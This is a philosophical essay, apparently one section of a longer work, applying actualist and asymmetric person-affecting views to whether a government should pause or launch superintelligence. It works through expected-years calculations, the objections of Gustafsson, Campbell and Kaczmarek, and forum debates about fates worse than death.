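Whether the equal plan or the seniority plan for sharing the benefits of a pause is better depends on who counts. For people alive today, the seniority plan gives 8,528 billion expected years, launching now gives 8,036 billion, and the equal plan gives 7,959 billion. If children born during the pause also count, the equal plan gives 9,324 billion and the seniority plan gives 9,113 billion.

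Suppose the government launches now and everyone dies. Only people alive today count, and the seniority plan would have been best for them, so the government should have chosen it. But if it had, the children would have existed and counted, and the equal plan would have been better, so the government is permitted to adopt the seniority plan only if it does not actually do so.

Spencer argues that a fact can make an option permissible only if it would still hold if we chose the option, since otherwise we could never use the permission. He compares this to the belief that you would make a good politician. Your record might support the belief, but if holding it is a strong sign of vanity, you lose your justification as soon as you form it.

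### Judging each option by the people it would leave

The version of actualism used so far is what Hare (2007) calls *strong actualism* in *Voices from another world*. Strong actualists judge every option by its effects on the people who actually exist. Hare argues that this leads to absurd results and contrasts it with *weak actualism*, on which we judge each option by its effects on the people who would exist if we chose it. Campbell and Kaczmarek think the name "weak actualism" is misleading, because weak actualists judge an option we reject by its effects on people who never become actual.

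Weak actualism removes the variance, so what we ought to do no longer depends on what we choose. With the small gain, each option is best for the people who would exist if we chose it, so launching and pausing are both permissible, whichever we choose. Weak actualism therefore still permits risking extinction.

Bax, in *What is Moral Actualism*, defends this version against Hare. In Bax's example, a woman moves to New York and so never has the baby she would otherwise have had. She need not consider its interests, because nothing she does will affect them. The example is persuasive for one woman's decision to move, but much less so when the same reasoning applies to every child anyone might ever have.

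Spencer prefers a third version, *stable actualism*. An option stably maximises value if it is best for the people who actually exist and would also be best for the people who would exist if we chose it. If any options pass both tests, only those are permissible. This rules out elusive permissions, because an option that stops being best once we choose it fails the second test.

Stability does not rule out launching, however. If we launch with the small gain, the people who actually exist are the same people who would exist if we launched. Launching is best for them, so it passes both tests, while pausing fails the first. If we pause, the results are reversed. Stable actualists therefore agree with strong actualists here, because the permission to launch is attractive.

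Spencer supports attractive permissions by considering how people should feel about a choice afterwards. If we create one happy person instead of another who would have been happier, he thinks we should be glad we did and not wish we had created the other person instead. The survivors of a successful launch and their children could likewise be glad of it. After a launch that kills everyone, nobody remains to be glad or sorry, so the permission lacks this support in the case where it matters most.

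Hare himself proposes that what matters is sometimes what would have happened to whoever would have been in your position, even if that person never exists, rather than what would have happened to you. This gives us a reason to prefer a launch that leaves the next generation better off, whoever its members are. The proposal is harder to apply to extinction, because then there is no next generation to compare with the one that might have existed.

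### Gustafsson's objection

Gustafsson, one of the two philosophers who argued that living people have a stake in the far future, thinks actualists have a worse problem than normative variance. He describes decisions with two steps. Alice already exists, and at the first step we either stop or go on. If we go on, we choose between two further options, and Bob may come to exist. The numbers are levels of welfare:

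| Choices | Case One: Alice | Case One: Bob | Case Two: Alice | Case Two: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | does not exist | 2 | does not exist |
| Go on, then take the first option | 2 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Go on, then take the second option | 4 | 1 | 3 | does not exist |

In Case One, if we went on, Bob would be certain to exist and would count. An actualist who adds up welfare would then choose the first option, which gives Alice 2 and Bob 5, over the second, which gives Alice 4 and Bob 1, because the totals are 7 and 5. Knowing this at the first step, we stop, since Alice gets 3 if we stop and only 2 if we go on. Bob then never exists, so Alice is the only person who counts, and following the theory at each step has left her with 3 when she could have had 4.

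One could reply that the outcome in which Alice gets 4 also contains Bob, who would then have counted too. Gustafsson designed Case Two to block this reply. In this case, we stop and leave Alice with 2, because if we went on we would take the first option, which is much better for Bob. But we could have gone on and taken the second option, in which only Alice exists and she gets 3. The population would have been the same as when we stop, and everyone in it would have been better off.

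The choice between launching and pausing can have the structure of Case One. Suppose the government will pick a plan for sharing the benefits only at the end of the pause and cannot commit to one earlier. By then the children will exist, so it will pick the equal plan. It therefore expects the pause to give people alive today 7,959 billion years, less than the 8,036 billion from launching now. It launches, and everyone dies. Yet a pause followed by the seniority plan would have given those people 8,528 billion expected years, about 60 more each than launching. If the launch had succeeded, the children born afterwards would also have counted, and launching would have had the highest total for everyone who counted. The objection therefore applies only to a launch that ends in extinction.

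#### Planning by what we could do

Actualists could respond by choosing the best plan they could carry out, without asking whether they would carry it out. The government would then begin the pause intending to follow the seniority plan. But when the pause ended, the children would count, and the government would switch to the equal plan. People alive today would get 7,959 billion years, less than if the government had launched. Gustafsson shows that this approach also fails in Case One for the same reason, and he constructs a longer case in which no available series of choices satisfies it at every step.

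#### Keeping the population fixed

Another response is to count the same people throughout. If the government will launch and everyone will die, we could count only people alive today, even when judging what it should do at the end of a pause that never happens. On this view, the government should choose the seniority plan at that point, which makes pausing better than launching for everyone who counts. Launching is therefore wrong, and Gustafsson's original objection no longer applies.

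Gustafsson asks how anyone could follow such a rule. At the end of a pause, officials would be surrounded by 1.3 billion children and have to treat them as people who do not actually exist. He also points out that the rule ignores easy improvements. Suppose Alice would get 2 under either option at the second step of Case One, while Bob would get 5 under the first and 1 under the second. If Bob is not in the fixed population, the rule does not count the second option as worse.

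We could avoid the officials' predicament about who is actual by counting only a fixed population that does not depend on our choice. The obvious candidate is everyone alive today, but that turns actualism into presentism. Launching is then right for the small gain and wrong for the large one, and children who will certainly exist no longer count until they are born.

#### Permitting both

Gustafsson's objection does not strictly apply to weak actualists. In Case One, going on would be best for Alice and Bob together, so weak actualists permit both going on and stopping, and nobody has to follow the path that is worse for Alice. In the AI example, they permit both the launch and the pause with the equal plan. But this hardly helps people alive today, because the government may still launch even though it could have done better for all of them. Gustafsson instead sets the weak version aside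 because it violates some compelling principles about how obligations fit together.

### An unused option that rules out the launch

Gustafsson's objection depends on the government being unable to commit in advance to a plan for sharing the benefits. If it could, it would be choosing among all three options at once. Campbell and Kaczmarek have an objection to actualism that applies to this kind of choice.

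In Campbell and Kaczmarek's example, Wilma can remain childless and have a welfare of 10. She could instead have a daughter, Pebbles, which would raise Wilma's welfare to 12 but give Pebbles a life slightly worse than no life, at −1. Or she could first take an expensive treatment, which would leave Wilma with 2 and Pebbles with 10. It would be wrong for Wilma to have a miserable child when she could have a happy one. But if she remains childless, she is the only actual person, and she is worse off than she would have been with a miserable child, so this is wrong too. She can avoid acting wrongly only by taking the treatment and having Pebbles, although this is far worse for her than remaining childless. Campbell and Kaczmarek call this the "Parent Trap", and they show that the strong, weak and stable versions all have this implication.

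The same problem arises with the plans for a pause, even though they involve no miserable lives. If the only options are launching now and pausing with the equal plan, a launch that ends in extinction is permissible, because people alive today could expect 8,036 billion years from it and only 7,959 billion from the pause. If the seniority plan is also an option, the launch is wrong, because those people could have expected 8,528 billion years under that plan. But the seniority plan is also wrong, because the children would count if the government adopted it. Only the equal plan is right if chosen, although it is the worst of the three for people alive today.

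An official who wanted a pause could therefore rule out an immediate launch by proposing a pause that was unfair to children, even if nobody would ever adopt it. (On a narrow view that minimises harm to particular individuals, a proposal to treat the children better had the opposite effect and made launching right.) But actualists approve of a launch that succeeds, so the official's proposal would make only a failed launch wrong.

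Spencer leaves open which option is permissible when none passes both of his tests, as happens here if the launch ends in extinction, but he suggests two ways to complete his theory. On the first, every option is then wrong. On the second, we should choose the option with the least *regret*, which is the gap between what an option gives the people who would exist if we chose it and the most they could have had. The regret is 492 billion years for the launch, 211 billion for the seniority plan and zero for the equal plan, so the government should have paused with the equal plan.

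Roberts uses a similar case to reject actualism. One person can live alone at a welfare of 10, have 12 while a second person has 1, or have 5 while the second person also has 5. Living alone at 10 seems acceptable, even though the first person could have had 12. Roberts's explanation is that getting 12 would have harmed the second person, which holds even if the second person never exists. If she is right, people alive today have no complaint about missing out on the seniority plan, because it would have treated the children badly. We should then compare the launch with the equal plan, which makes launching permissible again. Someone who agrees with Roberts can therefore hold that the launch is permissible when it is a good gamble for living people, whether or not it happens.

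### Deciding before we know who will exist

When a government decides whether to launch, it does not know which people will actually exist. To solve this problem, Cohen distinguishes what is right given the facts from what is right to do when we are uncertain of them. As Campbell and Kaczmarek explain his view, how wrong an act is depends on how much worse actual people fare than they could have, and we should choose the act with the least expected wrongness.

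This differs from the earlier table, which judged choices by the odds. Cohen's rule starts from how each choice would really turn out. With the small gain, there is a 70% chance that the AI is safe at both dates, a 27% chance that it is deadly at both, and a 3% chance that it is deadly now and safe after the pause. If we ignore the extra years that people live during the pause, the expected wrongness of each choice, in billions of long lives, is:

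| Choice | If new lives add to the total | If new lives add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Pause | 0 | 0.43 |

Launching is wrong only in the 3% case, where everyone dies, including 7.58 billion people who could have had long lives. The expected loss from launching is therefore 0.03 × 7.58 billion, or 0.23 billion. Pausing is wrong only if the AI is safe at both dates, because 0.62 billion people then die during an unnecessary pause. If new lives add nothing to the total, the expected loss from pausing is 0.70 × 0.62 billion, or 0.43 billion. This is larger than the loss from launching, so Cohen's rule favours launching. If new lives do add to the total, the 1.3 billion children born during the pause more than make up for those deaths, so pausing is never wrong and the rule favours it.

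In this example, an actualist who follows Cohen's rule and counts new lives as benefits would accept the pause for any reduction in risk, however small. This is surprisingly cautious for a view that seemed to excuse extinction, but the reason for it is unconvincing. If the AI was safe all along, an immediate launch would have led to just as many births and spared the 0.62 billion people who died. The children born during the pause outweigh those deaths only because the children they replaced never became actual and so do not count.

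With the large gain, the rule favours pausing either way. The expected wrongness of launching rises to 1.14 billion long lives, while that of pausing is still at most 0.43 billion.

Campbell and Kaczmarek accept that Cohen's rule may give useful guidance, but they still worry about elusive permissions. In some choices, every option becomes wrong once we take it, so someone who follows the rule still knows that they are acting wrongly. The choice between pausing and launching now is different, because a government that launched on the basis of Cohen's rule would know only that it might turn out to have acted wrongly, and that everyone would be dead if it had.

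## A future that may contain miserable lives

Every life in the shared example so far has been worth living, but some real lives are not, and most people think it would be wrong to knowingly create such a life. Presentism and necessitarianism cannot explain why, because neither counts a child whose existence depends on our choice, however badly the child suffers. Many person-affecting theorists therefore add the procreative asymmetry.

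Thomas states the asymmetry for a choice between creating nobody and creating some extra people, when the choice affects nobody else. If the extra people would certainly have bad lives, we ought not to create them. If they would certainly have good lives, we may create them but do not have to. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits Narveson with first formulating the idea in 1967. This section follows that paper in using "happy" for anyone whose life is worth living and "miserable" for anyone whose life is not.

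### Why only misery should count

Critics object that the asymmetry has no principled basis. If a possible child's pain is a reason not to create the child, it seems the child's joy should be a reason to create the child.

One common defence, as Thomas explains it, is that someone we create with a bad life is our victim and can complain about what we did, whereas declining to create someone who would have been happy leaves no victim to complain. Actualists can say something similar, since a miserable child we create is actual and a happy child we never create is not, but they then face the problems of letting the actual outcome decide who counts. A critic can also ask why a miserable person's complaint should matter when a happy person's reason to be grateful does not.

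Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that we have a reason to make sure that anyone we create has a life worth living. Creating a miserable child goes against this reason, while creating a happy child and having no child both satisfy it. Frick therefore rejects the idea that we should produce as much well-being as possible. His dissertation, *Making people happy, not making happy people* (2014), draws a parallel with promising, where we have a reason to keep the promises we make but no reason to make extra promises just to keep them.

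Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find this account more plausible than earlier ones but dispute that it explains the asymmetry without assuming one. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Frick switches between two meanings of "state-regarding reasons", one being reasons to bring valuable things into existence. The parallel with promising is also imperfect. Keeping a promise matters mainly because someone made it, whereas a happy life is good for the person living it whether or not anyone had a duty to provide it.

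A different defence of the asymmetry appeals to what is good or bad for the person created. Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (2020) explores the view that a bad life is worse for someone than never existing, while a good life is neither better nor worse for them than never existing, nor equally good. Critics can ask why good lives should be so much harder to compare with non-existence than bad ones.

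*Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* offers two further replies. The first is that suffering is bad wherever it occurs, but the absence of pleasure is a problem only if it deprives someone. The second relies on theories that define happiness as freedom from cravings and other troubles, so that untroubled contentment is as good as intense pleasure. On those theories, no life has positive value in itself, so creating one cannot be an improvement. They would also weaken the case for launching superintelligence, because 1,400 extra years could at best be free of trouble, and living people would gain mainly by getting the longer life they want.

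Another critic agrees that people must avoid creating a miserable child but need not create a happy one, and gives a more ordinary explanation. Avoiding a miserable child is usually easy, while creating a happy one takes a pregnancy and many years of work, which may be too much to require of anyone. If so, we have a reason to create happy lives, but parents' own interests normally outweigh it. A government choosing a launch date is not asking anyone to bear a child, so this explanation does not justify ignoring the happy people who would never exist if the launch failed.

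### Whether happy lives can make up for miserable ones

None of these defences settles what to do when a choice would create both happy and miserable people, as any decision about humanity's future will. The philosopher Nils Holtug argues that the asymmetry then favours extinction. Suppose people now alive would be equally happy to carry on the human race or to let it end by having no children. If they carried on, at least a few of the billions of later people would be miserable. Holtug says that their misery would count against creating them, while the happiness of the others would count for nothing.

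Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that Holtug assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. Supporters of the asymmetry have to reject this assumption anyway. They cannot say that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, because of Broome's argument about adding someone at 5 or at 100. They can say instead that the worlds with and without the extra person are incomparable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. This kind of neutrality can be "greedy", in Broome's word, and swallow up bad things. Mogensen's example has three outcomes:

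| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | does not exist | does not exist |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B adds a second and a third person to A, both with good lives. C adds the same two people, but the second is miserable and the third is happy. C is plausibly better than B, since the third person gains more than the second loses. If A were better than C, A would therefore also be better than B. But on the asymmetry, A is not better than B, because B only adds good lives. So A is not better than C either, even though C adds a miserable life.

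He uses a similar argument against David Benatar, who holds that it is always better never to have been born, because the pain in a life counts against starting it but the pleasure does not count in favour. Benatar concedes that a life with pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. But a life with a great deal of pleasure and a little pain can be better than a painless life with very little pleasure, so it cannot be worse than never existing either. On Benatar's view, nearly all of the children born during a pause would count as harmed by their existence, however happy they were.

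Greedy neutrality has an awkward side, because it can swallow up good things as well. An argument from a forum discussion shows how (one number here is slightly higher than in the original):

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | does not exist | does not exist |
| B | 5 | does not exist | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | does not exist |
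| D | 5 | −2 | 7 | does not exist |

B and C seem equally good, since they contain the same number of people at the same levels. D contains the same people as C and has more total welfare, so D is better than C and therefore better than B. If B were better than A, D would be better than A too. But D only adds a happy person to A, which is supposed to be neutral, so D is not better than A. B is therefore not better than A either, even though it prevents a miserable life and creates two good ones. This conclusion is hard to accept, especially for someone who thinks preventing miserable lives is important.

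Defenders can reply that the ranking of outcomes depends on which options are available or on who already exists, so we cannot chain the comparisons together in this way. A sceptic in the same discussion objected that we can compare outcomes that happen without anyone choosing between them.

#### Odds for one child and numbers for a group

Thomas gives another reason to let happy lives offset miserable ones. Suppose we can create Eve, and a coin toss will determine how well her life goes. If the coin lands heads or tails, she will have a wonderful life, with a welfare of 100. If it lands on its edge, she will have a slightly bad life, with a welfare of −1. A rule that minimises expected harm forbids creating her, because it counts only the bad outcome. Since any child might have a miserable life, the rule would also forbid having children, which Thomas rejects as a radical form of anti-natalism.

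He then imagines three possible children and three possible states of the world. In each state, two of the children are happy and one is slightly miserable, but the miserable child is different each time. Each child, like Eve, has good odds of a happy life, but one miserable child is certain to exist. Given his principles about risk, we cannot approve of the gamble for each child and condemn the result for the group. Anyone who thinks it permissible to have a child despite a small chance of a terrible life therefore has a reason to accept offsetting.

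Happiness can offset suffering without requiring anyone to create happy people. Thomas borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. Pummer builds a similar view in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. On this view, suffering gives us a requiring reason not to create a life, while happiness gives us only a permitting reason to create one, so people may continue the human race but don't have to.

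The opposing intuition is that one person's happiness does nothing for another person in agony. *Repugnance and replacement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes both ways of adding the asymmetry to a necessitarian view. The first counts everyone who will exist whichever option is chosen, plus anyone else with a bad life. The second also lets the good lives of possible people cancel the bad ones, but a surplus of good lives adds nothing. The essay describes the first as intuitive, though "quite antinatalist".

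### Miserable children born during a pause

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 1.3 billion children born during a ten-year pause, or 65 million, have lives not worth living. Suppose also that the same share of the children born after a successful launch now would have such lives.

| How dangerous the AI is now | Probability | Miserable children if we launch now | Miserable children if we pause |
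|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly | 30% | none | 65 million |
| Safe | 70% | 65 million | 65 million |
| Expected number | | 45.5 million | 65 million |

In expectation, about 20 million of these miserable lives therefore exist only because the pause avoided or postponed extinction. Without offsetting, they count against the pause, and the happiness of the other children has no weight. Preventing the births of miserable people then counts in favour of extinction.

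How much this matters depends on how bad a miserable life is compared with the loss of a long one. With the large gain, which cuts the extinction risk from 30% to 15%, pausing gives people alive today about 0.70 billion more expected long lives. For 19.5 million miserable lives to cancel that, each would have to be as bad as 36 lives of 1,400 years are good. If a miserable life lasts 80 years, each year of it would have to be about 630 times as bad as an ordinary year is good. The table shows the break-even risk for different levels of badness:

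| Badness of one miserable life, measured in long lives | Break-even risk without offsetting |
|---|---|
| Not counted | 24.3% |
| 1 | 24.0% |
| 10 | 21.7% |
| 36 | 15.0% |
| More than 94 | no pause is worthwhile |

For most people, then, the deaths of people now alive decide the question. Someone who thinks that no amount of ordinary good can outweigh extreme suffering would disagree if any of the 65 million suffered extremely.

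The case against pausing is stronger if superintelligence would end misery. No miserable children would then be born after a successful launch, and no children at all after a failed one, so all 65 million miserable children born during the pause would count against it. Each miserable life would need to be about as bad as 11 long lives are good to reverse the verdict in favor of pausing.

With offsetting, the miserable children usually do not affect the comparison. In the cases where only an immediate launch would be deadly, the pause gives long, happy lives to 95% of the children, or 0.185 billion in expectation. On Thomas's narrow, hard view, these good lives can cancel the misery of the other children but cannot outweigh any loss to people alive today. They cancel it completely as long as a miserable life is at most about nine and a half times as bad as a long life is good.

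### The far future counts again

The children born during a pause are few compared with everyone who might live later. Most person-affecting views give those later people little weight in choosing the launch date, but an asymmetric view without offsetting counts their misery in full. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that asymmetric views may therefore lead to longtermism, the view that our acts matter mainly because of their effects on the far future.

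In the large-gain case, the pause raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch by 15 percentage points. If a miserable life is as bad as a long life is good, then without offsetting, the pause is worse than launching now when the future contains more than about 4.6 billion miserable lives. If the share of people who are miserable stays at 5%, the current birth rate would produce that many miserable lives in about 700 years. In a larger future, a much smaller share would be enough. In a talk on his paper, Thomas mentions a possible 10¹⁶ future people. If one in a million of them were miserable, there would be ten billion miserable lives.

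On this view, launching now would then be the better choice because an early launch is more likely to kill everyone, and an even more dangerous launch would be better still. This conclusion is much harder to accept than the small consideration in favour of extinction that comes from children born during the pause. Offsetting avoids this conclusion as long as later lives are good on average.

Michael St Jules, who writes about population ethics on the Effective Altruism Forum, has said that human extinction is plausibly good, or not very important compared with other things, on asymmetric person-affecting views. He thinks this is especially likely if animals count. He adds that extinction could also be very bad on these views, but that the case for this is weaker without appealing to the happy people who would never live. Preventing extinction would save the billions of people now alive, but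 our descendants could far outnumber them, so he thinks it seems better to improve our descendants' lives, if they are going to exist, than to make their existence more likely.

People who give suffering enormous weight need not welcome extinction. In *Comments on “The Weight of Suffering”*, the Center for Reducing Suffering discusses the view that no amount of happiness can outweigh an extremely bad life. That view compares bad lives only with good ones, so its supporters can still hold that death, murder and violations of people's rights are comparably bad. A launch that killed 8.2 billion people would then be terrible in its own right. But with enough miserable lives in the future, this reply works only if preventing misery can't justify killing.

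Some defenders think we should distrust our intuitions about extinction here. Simon Knutsson cites Meacham's point that when we imagine the end of humanity, we also think of other things we value, such as the survival of species, cultures, traditions and knowledge. People may be right to care about these without thinking that happy lives are worth creating for their own sake. This explains why extinction can seem bad to someone who accepts the asymmetry, but it leaves open how much misery those values could outweigh.

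#### Preventing bad futures instead of extinction

Thomas applies his theories to a choice with three options. The first is to carry on as before, in which case the future will probably be great, but there are equal small chances of extinction and of a "drab" future in which lives are on average barely worth living. The other two options make people alive today worse off. One replaces the chance of extinction with an equal chance of a great future, and the other does the same for the chance of a drab future. He assumes that these two options have the same expected total welfare, and that the expected misery in the drab future exceeds the loss to people alive today.

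All four of Thomas's theories, narrow or wide and hard or soft, permit replacing the drab future and forbid carrying on as before. Only the two soft theories also permit removing the extinction risk, and none of the four requires it. Thomas finds it surprising that even the most permissive theory gives the long-term future great importance.

This result depends on how good lives offset bad ones. In his main version of the narrow, hard view, the good lives in one future must be compared with those in the other before they can cancel any misery. He tentatively rejects an alternative in which each future's good lives first cancel its own bad ones. Under that alternative, the misery in the drab future would disappear from the comparison, and people would have to carry on as before.

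His theories suggest that the case for pausing AI development depends on what the pause would be used to prevent. A pause that makes a drab or cruel future less likely can be worth the losses to living people, even when a pause used only to prevent extinction is not.

### Outcomes worse than death

In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, several people objected that it treats death as the worst result of a launch. One commenter warned that large numbers of people could instead end up in servitude they can never escape. The commenter thought this was a typical result of nearly succeeding at alignment, particularly if powerful people align the AI to themselves and use it to rule everyone else forever.

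Someone replied that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines were better than humans at everything. The powerful might still mistreat people out of sadism, but if they were merely selfish, they might help others when doing so required almost no sacrifice. The first commenter answered that the motive would be dominance, since powerful people often want others beneath them, as kings did when they made their subjects call them "Your Majesty". Another participant argued that with total power over so many people, at least some rulers would be sadistic. This participant doubted that the other rulers would restrain them and asked how veganism was doing, implying that humans have not been kind to the animals in their power.

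Bostrom says he leaves out "arcane" considerations such as simulations and aliens. One critic argued that fates worse than death do not belong in that category because they happen every day. The critic added that technology able to repair the body's cells could also keep people alive through far worse suffering than is possible now.

These fears matter even to a presentist, since the victims could be people alive today. We can add them to the go/no-go model. Suppose a launch has a 30% risk of extinction and a further probability b of leaving everyone in misery for 1,400 years, with each year as bad as k ordinary years are good. Launching is better than never launching when

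0.70 − b × (1 + k) > 40 / 1,400

The launch is worthwhile if b is below about 34% when k is 1, about 6% when k is 10, and about 0.7% when k is 100. Bostrom's 97% threshold for extinction is therefore little help to someone who thinks permanent subjection is a serious possibility.

The choice of when to launch is even more sensitive. If the pause cuts the extinction risk only from 30% to 27%, launching now is slightly better for living people. But suppose that launching now also carries a probability b of permanent misery, which the pause would halve. With k at 1, the pause becomes better if b is above about 2.3%. The asymmetry strengthens the case for pausing because it also counts everyone born into subjection later.

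### Delay, speed or neither

An asymmetric view favours delay if haste makes futures full of suffering more likely, but speed if a successful launch would quickly end existing misery. Bostrom lists widespread human and animal suffering as one of the downsides of not building superintelligence. Under the assumption above, about 6.5 million miserable children are born each year.

If superintelligence would end misery, a ten-year pause adds 65 million miserable lives. If a bad launch would lead to ten billion miserable lives, the pause prevents more misery than it adds when it cuts the chance of such a launch by more than 0.65 percentage points. If a bad launch would lead to a trillion, the threshold is 0.0065 points. This comparison leaves out deaths among the living and any miserable people who would be born later only because the pause prevented extinction.

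In an exchange with St Jules, an advocate of a global moratorium on superintelligence argued that it would reduce both the risk of extinction and the risk of vast suffering caused by AI. The advocate said it would also leave time to prevent suffering caused by humans, for example by keeping factory farming out of space. St Jules was not convinced that a moratorium was the best way to reduce suffering. A pause might give more groups time to catch up on research and build data centres, so that more of them would be ready to train advanced AI when the pause ended. Conflicts among them could then cause enormous suffering. The advocate replied that a proper moratorium would make this research as taboo as eugenics, and St Jules asked whether a country could opt out and others follow.

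Stopping AI would also leave humans in charge, which would do little to reassure someone who mainly fears cruelty. An essay quoted in the exchange argued that preventing horrific futures under human control is roughly as urgent as preventing them under AI control. The moratorium's advocate thought this unjustified, because superintelligence would be far more powerful than humanity and could cause much more suffering. In another discussion, a commenter noted that aligning AI with human interests would not be enough if humans did not care about animals or sentient AI systems. If people controlled superintelligence, its power would also let them cause more suffering.
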